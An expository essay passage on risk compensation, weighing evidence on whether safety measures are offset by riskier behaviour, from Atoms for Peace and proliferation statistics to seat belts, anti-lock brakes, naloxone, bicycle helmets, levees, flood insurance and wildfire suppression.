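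Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because Miller deliberately left out research reactors, including the one that made India's plutonium. Israel had no power program. Power stations are large, expensive and dependent on foreign fuel, which gives suppliers leverage over their owners. Supplying a research reactor gives much less leverage, and training scientists gives almost none. Research reactors and training made up much of what Atoms for Peace supplied in its first years, so Miller's result is weak evidence in defence of Atoms for Peace, but it suggests that the later trade in power stations, under inspection, was safer than the early aid.

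### Fifteen weapons programs in 47 years

Both sides of this dispute work with an outcome that almost never happens. Miller's simplest comparison covers 1954 to 2000 and counts one "country-year" for each country in each year. The number of programs started follows from his percentages:

| | Country-years | Programs started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
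| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

A country's yearly chance of starting a weapons program is about two and a half times as high with a power reactor as without one. The difference is 0.31 percentage points, or about three extra weapons programs for every 1,000 country-years.

Suppose a supplier is thinking of helping ten countries build nuclear power stations and wants to know the risk over the next 20 years, or 200 country-years. If nuclear power caused the whole difference in the table, the supplier should expect 200 × 0.31% = 0.62 extra weapons programs. Four of the nine countries that pursued a bomb alongside a power program eventually got the bomb. At that rate, the supplier should expect about 0.28 extra nuclear-armed countries.

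Part of the difference surely has another cause, because countries with power stations also tend to have more industry. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, the increase fell from about 150% to 40%. The ten power programs would then add about 0.16 weapons programs and 0.07 nuclear-armed countries. Whether that is a small risk depends on L, the loss per event. For a nuclear war, L is so large that adding even 0.07 nuclear-armed countries might not be worth the cheaper electricity.

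The difference also rests on very few cases. Countries with power reactors started four weapons programs in 47 years, compared with an expected 1.6 if they had started them at the same rate as other countries. If power reactors had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. One of the four programs was Iran's, which began after war had halted work on the country's unfinished power station. Without Iran, the remaining difference could much more easily be chance. If only finished, operating reactors count, the result reverses, with a yearly chance of starting a program of 0.17% for countries with one and 0.25% for those without. The 0.17% reflects a single program, Argentina's, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

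These findings don't show that nuclear power is harmless. With 15 starts to study, a researcher could easily miss a real increase of 40%. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, but he points out that most of his estimates were small and negative, which would be unlikely if the harmful effect were large. That seems fair, but a moderate harmful effect remains possible.

### Yugoslavia's scientists

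Philipp Bleek's statistical models did not support Kroenig's or Fuhrmann's conclusions. In some of the models, countries that received civilian aid were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek didn't believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that he had left out a third factor. Hymans (2011) took the result more seriously and proposed a reason for it in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*.

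Hymans objected that most writers on the subject assume a country successfully acquires whatever technology a supplier offers. Research on other kinds of technology transfer shows that transfers often fail, partly because people can learn much of the practical skill only through hands-on experience. He added a political reason. A bomb program needs its best scientists to spend years on secret work that the rest of the world disapproves of. Civilian cooperation sends those same scientists to foreign laboratories, where they make contacts and learn what they could earn and publish abroad. Some emigrate, and those who stay can use the threat of leaving when they argue with the government about what they work on.

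Yugoslavia under Tito was a hard test for this idea because it received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, with minimal conditions. According to Hymans, its foreign ties made its scientists more willing to complain or emigrate, which hastened the collapse of the nuclear program. If aid simply built capacity, Yugoslavia should have become much better able to make a bomb.

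One country's experience can show that the mechanism is possible but not how common it is, and scientists had unusual reasons to leave communist Yugoslavia. Foreign careers can also help a weapons program, as Abdul Qadeer Khan's did in Pakistan. Even in Yugoslavia, where the scientists may have left, the aid created a lasting danger because highly enriched uranium remained near Belgrade until 2002.

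Hymans makes it hard to treat every trained scientist as a step towards a bomb. In the formula, training raises N if the scientists stay and work for the government, but it may lower N if they emigrate. A signed agreement doesn't show which happened.

### The treaty that came with the aid

All of these studies compare countries that received aid with countries that did not, so they can't measure a benefit that reached both groups. The main benefit claimed for Atoms for Peace is the inspections and the treaty that grew out of it, which may have made every country less likely to build a bomb, whether or not it received aid.

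An invented example shows how large the omission could be. Suppose that, with no treaty or inspections, each of 100 countries would have a 1% chance per year of starting a weapons program. The treaty lowers this to 0.2%, but 15 of the countries also receive aid that raises their chance to 0.5%. A researcher would correctly find that aid makes a weapons program two and a half times as likely. But the expected number of new programs still falls from 1 per year to about 0.25. The aid adds 15 × 0.3% = 0.045 programs per year and the treaty removes 100 × 0.8% = 0.8, so the offset ratio, B, is about 0.06.

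That calculation counts the treaty as a benefit of the aid. If countries would have signed without the offer of aid, the aid only added danger. So whether Atoms for Peace made the world safer depends less on Fuhrmann's 11% than on whether countries needed the promise of technology to sign.

Fuhrmann's results don't justify his doubt that the IAEA is effective. He reasoned that aid seemed to spread weapons in spite of the agency's inspections, but inspections might have prevented most of the harm that aid would otherwise have done. His comparison can't show how much they prevented, because it was made almost entirely within the era of inspections.

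The evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty works is open to the same objections as the evidence against aid. In Fuhrmann's models, countries that had signed the treaty were about 90% less likely to start a weapons program using one list of program start dates. Using the other list, they were about 55% less likely, a difference that could be due to chance. But a government with no interest in a bomb gives up nothing by signing, so low interest may explain both why countries signed and why they didn't start programs. North Korea signed, accepted Soviet help, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

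The aid may not be why countries stayed in the treaty. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that countries that had promised not to build weapons were less likely to receive nuclear technology than countries that hadn't. Suppliers were therefore not keeping their side of the bargain very well, but most members stayed anyway. Many had other reasons to stay, such as an American security guarantee or the wish to keep a neighbour from getting a bomb. On the other hand, supplying fuel for power stations in Taiwan and South Korea allowed the United States to threaten to cut it off, and both gave up their weapons programs in the late 1970s.

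Counting only bombs also leaves out countries that could build one quickly. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium without acquiring a weapon, and 15 of them had power programs. He thinks this is much less dangerous than a finished arsenal, since a country without a bomb can't start a nuclear war, but it is still dangerous. Iran, for example, counts as a success by this measure because it has no bomb, despite the enrichment that preceded the 2025 attacks.

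Atoms for Peace should also be compared with the same aid on the stricter terms that suppliers adopted after India's test. The most damaging help, including the Indian and Israeli reactors, came before the treaty and under weak conditions or none. The inspections and supply rules that now apply came later, and they did not depend on India first having an uninspected reactor. Atoms for Peace may well have been a partial offset compared with no aid at all, but compared with aid on the later terms, it added danger and brought very little extra benefit.

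## Risk compensation in individual behaviour

Researchers can measure how people respond to safety measures much more precisely in driving than in weapons programs, because new weapons programs are rare and road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans every year. When driving becomes safer, some drivers may take more chances, which economists call risk compensation. In the formula, a seat belt lowers L, the loss per crash, but a driver who then becomes careless raises p, the chance of a crash.

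### Peltzman's model

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that the rules made accidents less harmful and that drivers responded by taking more risk.

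In his model, fast or inattentive driving benefits drivers, for example by saving time or effort, but raises their chance of a crash. Protection makes each crash less harmful, so drivers have less reason to avoid risky driving and do more of it.

In an invented example, driving fast saves a driver time she values at $3 a week but raises her weekly chance of a crash from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A crash would cost her $40,000 in injuries, so driving fast adds $4 a week to her expected cost, and she drives slowly. Then a seat belt halves the cost of a crash to $20,000. Driving fast now adds only $2, so she speeds up. She saves time, but her expected injury cost is still $4 a week (1 in 10,000 × $40,000 before the belt, 2 in 10,000 × $20,000 with it).

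The result depends on the numbers. If driving fast were worth $1.50 to her and raised her chance of a crash only to 1.5 in 10,000, her expected injury cost would fall from $4 to $3, a partial offset. If it were worth $5 and raised the chance to 3 in 10,000, the cost would rise to $6, and the belt would backfire. She would still be glad to have the belt, because the time she saves is worth more to her than the added injury cost. The model therefore predicts that drivers will take more risk, but it doesn't predict how much more.

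Pedestrians are worse off in all three versions of the model, because they face more crashes and get neither the belt's protection nor the time drivers save. Most tests of the model therefore measure deaths among people outside the car.

In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), Leonard Evans doubted that drivers make this kind of calculation. He found it hard to imagine a drunk driver speeding up to get home at 1:42 a.m. rather than 1:45. But people can respond to protection without calculating anything, for example by relaxing a little when the car feels safe.

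### Evans's feedback formula

Evans, a traffic-safety researcher, wanted to describe the size of the response without assuming a reason for it. He wrote:

**Actual safety change = (1 + f) × engineering change**

The engineering change is the reduction in harm that a measure would bring if people did not change their behaviour. The number f is the proportion by which changes in behaviour increase or decrease that reduction. Replacing −B with f in the earlier formula for net gain, R × (1 − B), gives R × (1 + f).

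Suppose engineers expect a measure to prevent 100 deaths a year.

- If f = 0, nobody changes their behaviour in a way that matters, and the measure prevents all 100 deaths.
- If f = −0.4, it prevents (1 − 0.4) × 100 = 60. B is 0.4, a partial offset.
- If f = −1.2, the result is (1 − 1.2) × 100 = −20, meaning 20 more deaths than before. B is 1.2, and the measure backfires.

f can also be positive, when people become more careful. Evans suggested that fastening a seat belt might do this by reminding the driver that crashes happen.

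He found examples across the whole range. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction and chose the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The researchers could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave the drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting smaller gaps. If safety is measured by this margin, f is about −0.74.

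Evans's clearest example of backfire is the painted pedestrian crossing. Over five years, cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the rate per user was still about twice as high. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. That may be right, but cities don't choose where to paint crossings at random. If they painted the busiest roads first, some of the difference is due to heavier traffic.

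### Three claims of different strength

Almost everyone accepts that some protection makes some people less careful, so B is above 0. Peltzman made the much stronger empirical claim that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which implies that B is about 1.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to get back to it. On this view, B returns to 1 for every safety measure that doesn't change the target, and only measures that make people want less risk can save lives in the long run.

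Road deaths don't fit this theory. Evans pointed out that the American death rate per mile was more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and more than nine times as high on some rural roads as on urban motorways. Wilde's target is for risk per hour, not per mile, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion brings the differences close to zero. Explaining the decline since 1921 by a fall in the target itself would make the theory nearly impossible to test, and wouldn't explain why the same driver accepts different risks on two roads in one afternoon.

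*Risk homeostasis theory* (Hoyes et al.) provides some evidence on the other side. It used a simulation in which people could fully cancel a change in risk by behaving differently, and on some driving behaviours they more than cancelled it. But nobody can get hurt in a simulation, so the participants had little reason to keep the extra safety.

### Peltzman's data

Peltzman estimated what the death rate would have been without the car safety rules and compared it with the actual rate. According to *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977), Peltzman found that the rules had protected people inside cars, but that extra deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists had cancelled the gain.

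Peltzman's conclusion depends entirely on that estimate of an unregulated America. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when reconstructed, were too unstable to use for predictions, and that some variables were chosen arbitrarily and important ones were missing. Motorcyclist deaths are a particular problem because motorcycling was growing quickly in those years, so more riders would have died even if car drivers had changed nothing.

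Later work with better data mostly found large benefits. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the direct effect of the safety devices was far larger.

Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, compared vehicles that came under the federal rules with vehicles that didn't, allowing for type and age, so he didn't need to predict a national trend. Using records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, he estimated that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated vehicles also killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists per mile, whereas Peltzman's result implies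 that they should have killed more. People who buy newer, safer cars may drive more carefully anyway, so the exact number is doubtful, but only a very large difference between drivers could account for all 37,000.

In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He said that his critics accept the basic theory and that the debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. He has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt.

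### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had done so. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used the differences in timing to study the laws' effects. They had yearly figures on deaths and belt use for every state from 1983 to 1997, with the belt-use figures coming mostly from observers who counted at junctions.

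In a simple comparison, states with higher seat-belt use had more road deaths, both inside and outside cars. Earlier researchers had taken this pattern as proof of risk compensation. But people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, which would produce the same pattern. Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that came from new laws. They found that a 10% rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3%, with no significant change in deaths among other road users.

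That second result is imprecise. The best estimate is that a 10% rise in belt use is associated with 0.4% fewer deaths outside cars, but the 95% margin of error runs from about 2.8% fewer to 2% more. Around 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other road users were dying each year. Even at the upper end of that range, the rise in belt use would cause about 100 more deaths outside cars while preventing about 450 inside them. These data therefore make a net increase in deaths very unlikely, but they don't rule out a partial offset.

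Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. If risk compensation explained the whole gap, B would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Their own explanation was that the government had estimated belt use from people in fatal crashes rather than from ordinary traffic.

In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a seat belt. The rise disappeared in another version. They didn't think compensation explained it, but they had no other explanation.

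Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* and extended it to 2019. The stricter law cut occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. In most of their tests, deaths outside cars did not change, and the unexplained 8% rise was no longer significant over the longer period. However, when they gave more weight to states with more people, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states moved from the weaker law to the stricter one. Some drivers may have compensated, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

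Italy's penalty-points law may have had a larger side effect because drivers could choose which rules to obey. Seat-belt offences fell by 68% while other traffic offences hardly changed, according to Benedettini and Nicita (2011). They argue that drivers obeyed the easiest rule and then sped and drove drunk more often. Accidents still fell by 10%.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. One researcher predicted from German crash records that fitting them to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

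A trial with Munich taxis then tested this by assigning drivers at random to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so careful drivers could not pick the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, according to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, and studied the drivers' behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overrating the brakes in some conditions.

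B was about 1 when measured by the number of crashes, as risk homeostasis predicts. But Evans reports that the added crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so harm still fell, though by less than the engineers had expected. Taxi drivers are also unusual because they earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

Other drivers may compensate less. The American road-safety agency, NHTSA, lent people cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without, and found no significant difference in how they drove. But a month may be too short for someone who seldom brakes hard to learn what the brakes can do. A British study from TRL suggests a different reason for the disappointing results of anti-lock brakes. Older men and women had more accidents in cars with them, possibly because some could not press the pedal hard enough. That would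 be a design fault that more careful driving would not fix.

### Naloxone

Naloxone restores breathing after an overdose of heroin, fentanyl or another opioid. Many health services now give it to drug users and their friends to keep at home. Some doctors and politicians worry that people will take more drugs, or take them more dangerously, if they have it at hand.

The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee made the best-known case for this worry. R Street's *Reviewed Work* summarises them as arguing that wider access to naloxone increased opioid abuse and crime and had no effect on overdose deaths, which would put B at about 1. They offered two explanations, that people used drugs in riskier ways and that people whom naloxone had saved went on using drugs. The second doesn't involve compensation, and it counts people's survival as part of the problem.

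Other population studies found that naloxone laws reduced overdose deaths by 9% to 14%, according to *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions*. These findings are hard to choose between because so much else was changing. The 2025 review *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* reports that American opioid deaths rose from 33,091 in 2015 to 80,411 in 2021. Much of the rise came from fentanyl, which reached different states at different times. If fentanyl arrived soon after a state passed a naloxone law, the law would seem to have failed.

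Studies that follow individual users avoid this problem, and their results count against Doleac and Mukherjee's. A systematic review by Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, found no evidence that take-home naloxone encourages wider opioid use, though little of the research it covered was of good quality, according to AusDoc's *Review debunks take-home naloxone ‘myth’*. A later cohort study, *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, found that people who inject drugs did not inject more often after the training, take more benzodiazepines (sedatives that make an overdose more likely to kill) or spend more of their time using alone, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Take-Home Naloxone Does Not Lead To Riskier Drug Use*. The study relied on self-reports and did not cover some dangers, including fentanyl.

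There are also good reasons to expect little compensation here. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* points out that naloxone brings on sudden withdrawal, which opioid users hate. An unconscious person also can't give it to himself, so anyone who relied on it would have to take drugs in company, which is safer than taking them alone. B is probably well below 1, although the studies can't show that it is zero.

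### Bicycle helmets

Critics of bicycle helmets argue that cyclists who wear one take more risks and that drivers give them less room.

The best evidence for the first claim comes from a laboratory experiment. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted volunteers with an eye tracker attached to either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers thought the headgear was only there to hold the tracker. Those in helmets scored higher on tests of risk taking. Peltzman's model doesn't predict this, because a helmet could not have protected them from anything in the tests. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought safety to mind, but many experiments on unconscious cues of this kind have failed to replicate. The volunteers also weren't riding bicycles, so the experiment didn't test whether helmets change how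 people cycle.

The second claim comes from a study in which Ian Walker, the only cyclist, rode with and without a helmet and measured how closely drivers passed him. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and found that the helmet did not affect how often drivers came within a metre, but his distance from the kerb did.

*Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of earlier meta-analyses, concluded that helmets' protection against injury probably outweighs any change in cyclists' behaviour. It left open whether that change makes cyclists more or less careful. Among newer hospital studies, *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* found this association in Oslo, while *Hospitalizations After Bicycle Accidents*, a Spanish study from 2026, found that injuries were about equally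 severe overall with and without a helmet. The two results are compatible because helmets protect only the head. Hospital records also leave out cyclists whose helmets kept them from needing hospital treatment, which makes helmets look less useful than they are.

(Laws that make helmets compulsory may also put some people off cycling. That would cost them exercise, which is a real harm, but not because anyone is riding more dangerously. The drop doesn't always last.)

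### When people compensate more

People can respond only to protection they notice. Evans knew of no case in which a safety improvement that drivers couldn't see, such as a steel beam inside a car door, had measurably changed how they drove. But people don't always respond to protection they do notice. Everybody notices a seat belt, yet Evans put f for belt laws between −0.1 and 0.2.

Evans thought that people respond much more to things that happen often than to rare disasters. A driver notices better brakes or tyres every time she uses them, and they affect whether she crashes. A seat belt matters only in a crash, which she doesn't expect to have. Evans compared this with speeding, where the prospect of a $20 fine slows drivers down more than the risk of death does. If he is right, Peltzman's idea is a good one, but seat belts are a poor example of it. Peltzman's model treats making crashes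 less severe much like making them less likely, but drivers seem to respond mainly to the change in likelihood.

People also compensate more when they gain from taking the extra risk, as a taxi driver does by finishing a trip sooner. These gains differ between people. An Israeli study of police records, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, found that cars with certain safety systems had more speeding tickets, but only if they also had parking tickets. Cars with these systems may get more speeding tickets because they are newer and faster, but that wouldn't explain why the difference appears only among cars with parking tickets.

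Finally, B should be larger when somebody else suffers the harm. The driver in the invented example stops increasing her speed once her own injuries would outweigh the time saved, but a pedestrian's injuries give her no such reason to stop. The data support this condition less than theory does, since most of the seat-belt studies found no clear rise in deaths outside the car.

Partial offset is common in the traffic and health studies, but convincing cases of backfire are rare. For seat belts, naloxone and helmets, the offset is often too small to detect. The painted crossings are the best candidate for backfire, though that result has another possible explanation. But drivers, cyclists and drug users all bear much of the harm from their own carelessness, which gives them a reason to stop taking more risk before B reaches 1. That reason is weaker for a developer who builds behind a levee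 and expects the public to pay for flood damage, or for an AI company that releases a stronger system because safeguards exist.

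## Flood defences and fire suppression that let danger build up

A levee is an earth bank that keeps a river off the land beside it. In the formula, a levee lowers p, the yearly chance of a flood, but raises L, the loss when one comes, because people build on land that now looks safe. White's *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), a University of Chicago geography dissertation, described how that building can cancel the protection, which researchers now call the levee effect. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Gilbert F. White, PhD* quotes White's best-known line, "Floods are acts of God, but flood losses are largely acts of man." A town may take decades to fill the land behind a new levee, whereas a driver can respond to better brakes within weeks.

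*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. In 1964, engineers built levees around Char Jabbar, a village in what is now Bangladesh, and many people moved in. In November 1970, a cyclone sent water over the levees and about 6,000 people died. But the cyclone killed several hundred thousand people along the coast, so some of the settlers would have been in danger even if they had lived elsewhere.

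### How much growth cancels a levee

In an invented example, a river has a 1 in 20 chance each year of flooding a district and destroying all the property there, which is worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. A levee cuts the chance of a flood to 1 in 100, but over the following decades the property behind it grows in value to $6 billion, which raises the expected loss to $60 million a year.

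The levee cut the expected loss on the original property by $40 million, from $50 million to $10 million, but the $5 billion of new property added $50 million in expected loss. B is 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, so the levee has backfired.

The levee made floods five times rarer, so it would have broken even if property had grown fivefold, to $5 billion. In general, the break-even growth is the old chance of flooding divided by the new one. A levee that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 would break even only if property grew fiftyfold, so a very high levee is much less likely to backfire than a modest one. The Netherlands took this approach. For decades, Dutch law required the dikes around its most crowded provinces to withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

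Growth counts against the levee only if the levee caused it. If the property in the example would have doubled to $2 billion anyway, the levee removes $80 million a year in flood losses and adds $40 million, so B falls to 0.5.

The harm also arrives late. If the levee makes the value of property grow by 5% a year from $1 billion, and it would not have grown otherwise, the expected loss stays below the original $50 million for the first 33 years. Anyone who evaluated the levee after ten years would rightly call it a success based on the figures up to then.

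Expected loss leaves out two things that matter to residents, the size of each flood and what they gain from the land. In an average century, the district used to have five floods costing $1 billion each and now has one costing $6 billion. The larger flood is harder to recover from, and fewer residents will have been through a flood before. Like Peltzman's driver, residents may still be better off with more risk if the new homes and businesses are worth more to them than the extra $10 million a year in expected losses.

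### Comparing protected and unprotected places

The largest American test is *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It combined a national database of levees with decades of yearly land-cover maps to measure how fast built-up land spread before and after each levee was built. After construction, built-up land spread 62% faster on the protected floodplains and 29% faster in the surrounding counties.

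That is good evidence of a levee effect, but the effect is much too small for the levee to backfire. Suppose a floodplain has 100 hectares of built-up land and adds 2 hectares a year. If building there had sped up only as much as it did across the county, the floodplain would have about 229 built-up hectares after 50 years. With the levee it has 262, which is 14% more. If the levee made floods five times rarer, B would be about 0.04. Built-up area is an imperfect measure, since people may also put up taller or more expensive buildings, and some towns will be far above the average. But for the levee to backfire, the property at risk would have to be more than five times what it would otherwise have been.

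The main problem with such comparisons is that governments build levees where they expect growth, because a levee is easier to justify when there will be more to protect. The protected land might therefore have filled up faster even without the levee. Comparing it with the county helps only in part, because officials also choose where in the county to build levees. PreventionWeb's *Settling in the zone* lists several reasons people build in flood zones in Europe and Central Asia that have nothing to do with levees, including seaside tourism, a shortage of safe land and weak zoning. Counting growth that would have happened anyway makes the levee effect look larger than it is, so correcting for this would put the average American levee even further from backfiring.

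The average also combines counties with opposite trends. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, an essay about the project, shows that building sped up after the levee in some counties and slowed down in others. The national effect weakened over time, and since the late 1970s it has run in the opposite direction. Ding and colleagues credit laws that restricted building on floodplains. That is plausible, though the best land behind the older levees may simply have already been built on by then.

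The comparison is cleaner in Bangladesh, where the Jamuna River has had a levee on its west bank and none on its east bank since the 1960s. Ferdous and colleagues compared two districts on opposite banks and found 1,730 people per square kilometre on the protected side and 1,100 on the other. The population was also growing faster on the protected side, at about 1.3% a year compared with 0.9%. They also compared two west-bank towns that had grown at similar rates before the levee, and found that the one that later got stronger defences grew faster.

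In the record flood of 2017, death rates were higher in the better-protected places. In the countryside, the rate was 3 per 100,000 people in the better-protected areas and 1 in the less-protected areas. In the towns, the rates were 2 and 1. The water covered a similar share of the protected and unprotected land, so Ferdous and colleagues suggest that people behind levees were less prepared. But the rates imply only about three deaths among the 111,000 people in the protected countryside and one or two among the 146,000 in the unprotected countryside, a difference that one boat accident could produce. Ferdous and colleagues also advise caution, and they note that the protected areas suffer less damage in ordinary years and have become richer.

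Fusinato, Kobiyama and de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of the levee effect and similar responses to other kinds of protection. About 70% found conclusive evidence of such an effect, and only three found that it was absent or had been reduced. These figures may overstate how common the effect is, because researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem. Also, 24 of the 56 studies looked only at growth in people or property, which the reviewers argue can't prove the effect by itself because residents may also have become better prepared. Even a proven levee effect shows only that B is above 0.

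### Flood insurance below cost

Suppose a house on a floodplain has a 1% chance per year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage. Insurance that covered the expected loss would cost $1,000 a year. If the government sells that insurance for $400, somebody who values the riverside location at $700 a year will build there, although the location costs the owner and taxpayers a combined $1,000 a year. Without the subsidy, they would build somewhere less likely to flood.

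The United States has sold federal flood insurance since 1968, and it charged many owners of older buildings less than their risk justified. Yet *Beyond bigger and better* (Rumsey 2010), a history of White's influence, treats the law that created the program as a victory for his ideas. Towns could join only if they adopted rules for building on floodplains, such as raising new houses above the expected flood level. The subsidy encouraged people to stay on floodplains, while the rules made new building there more expensive. If the rules helped cause the reversal that Ding and colleagues found, the rules may have done more good than the subsidy did harm. Since 2021 the government has been moving premiums closer to each building's risk, but it limits how fast they can rise.

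The rules can also encourage building just outside the mapped flood zone, where they stop applying. Inside the zone, which has at least a 1% yearly chance of flooding, an owner with a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance. Just outside it, that requirement ends even though the flood risk may not, and PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* explains that this makes building there cheaper. According to *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain*, 24% of all developed land in the country lies outside the zone but within 250 metres of its boundary. Some of that development predates the maps, since Americans were building towns beside rivers long before 1968. A levee that meets the federal standard moves the boundary, so the people behind it can drop their insurance just as the levee effect begins.

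### Putting out the small fires

The US government has had a policy of suppressing wildfires since 1910. In many dry conifer forests of the American West, fires used to spread along the ground every decade or so, burning brush and small trees but leaving the large trees alive. When firefighters put these fires out, dead wood and young trees accumulate. The next fire has more to burn and can climb into the treetops, where it is much harder to stop. Foresters call this the fire suppression paradox.

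Fire suppression differs from the levee effect because it increases the hazard itself. Fuel builds up in a forest whether or not anyone lives nearby. A levee doesn't add water to the river, so a town can prevent the levee effect by keeping people off the land behind it.

Suppose small fires in a forest would do an average of $1 million of damage a year, but firefighters stop all of them. Each year there is also a 2% chance of a fire they can't stop, which does $3 million of damage for every year since the forest last burned. After 10 years without a fire, the expected loss from such a fire is 2% × $30 million, or $0.6 million a year, so B is 0.6. After 50 years, the expected loss is $3 million a year and B is 3, even if no houses have been built in that time.

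After 50 years of putting out fires, stopping is dangerous too, because the next fire would burn the fuel that has built up. Somebody has to remove that fuel first, by cutting it or by prescribed burning, which means lighting small fires on purpose in mild weather.

### Suppression bias

In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024), Kreider, Higuera and colleagues described a second effect, the suppression bias, that doesn't depend on fuel building up. Firefighters can easily put out a mild fire but not an extreme one, so the fires that remain are mostly extreme. American records show this pattern. According to a brief from the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network (2026), the Forest Service stops about 99% of fires before they reach 300 acres, and the other 1% account for nearly all the burned area.

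Kreider and colleagues had to use a simulation, because almost no landscape is free of firefighting and could serve as a comparison. They started millions of imaginary fires and ran each one under five policies, with the same weather and fuel every time. The policies ranged from no suppression to an attack within an hour. Under the most aggressive policy:

- The share of each fire's area that burned severely was more than twice as high as with no suppression.
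- Average severity rose by as much as a century of climate change would have raised it.
- The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% with no suppression.

Suppression can increase the share of burned land that burns severely and still reduce the total area that burns severely, so these results don't show that it causes more severe fire overall. Suppose that 100,000 acres would burn without firefighters, 20% of them severely, which is 20,000 acres. With firefighters, only 10,000 acres burn, but 45% of them severely, which is 4,500 acres. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned. In a separate simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active firefighting cut the total area burned by up to 89%.

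The suppression bias therefore can't make firefighting backfire by itself, because removing mild fires raises the average severity without making any remaining fire worse. Losing the mild fires matters because they would have cleared fuel. The simulation left out this effect, since no fire in it affected a later one, and Kreider and colleagues reasonably say that this could make their estimate of the harm too low. It also means that any argument that suppression backfires has to depend on the buildup of fuel.

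The simulation suggests that firefighters would do better to let mild fires burn and concentrate on more intense ones. This reduced the severe share by about 15% compared with no suppression. It is harder in practice, because some fires are too intense to stop and a mild fire near a town may not stay mild.

### Testing the fuel explanation

If fuel build-up makes severe fires more likely, a mild fire should make a severe one in the same place less likely for some years. An earlier study of California's conifer forests found a 60% reduction in this risk that lasted at least six years, according to Stanford University (2023). Stanford University's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) describes a later study by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke, which used two decades of satellite data on nearly all of California's large fires. They found that a mild fire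 immediately cut the risk of a very severe one by 92%. Some protection lasted up to a decade and extended about 5 kilometres into land that had not burned.

The protection that follows a mild fire fades over time, as one would expect if the fuel is growing back. It shouldn't fade if these places were safer all along because their ground is damp or their trees are sparse, conditions that also make fires burn mildly.

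In shrubland, by contrast, the protection faded within four years and did not clearly reduce the risk of very severe fires. So the fuel explanation works poorly for the shrub-covered hills of southern California, where the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 began. Putting fires out quickly there probably has few hidden drawbacks.

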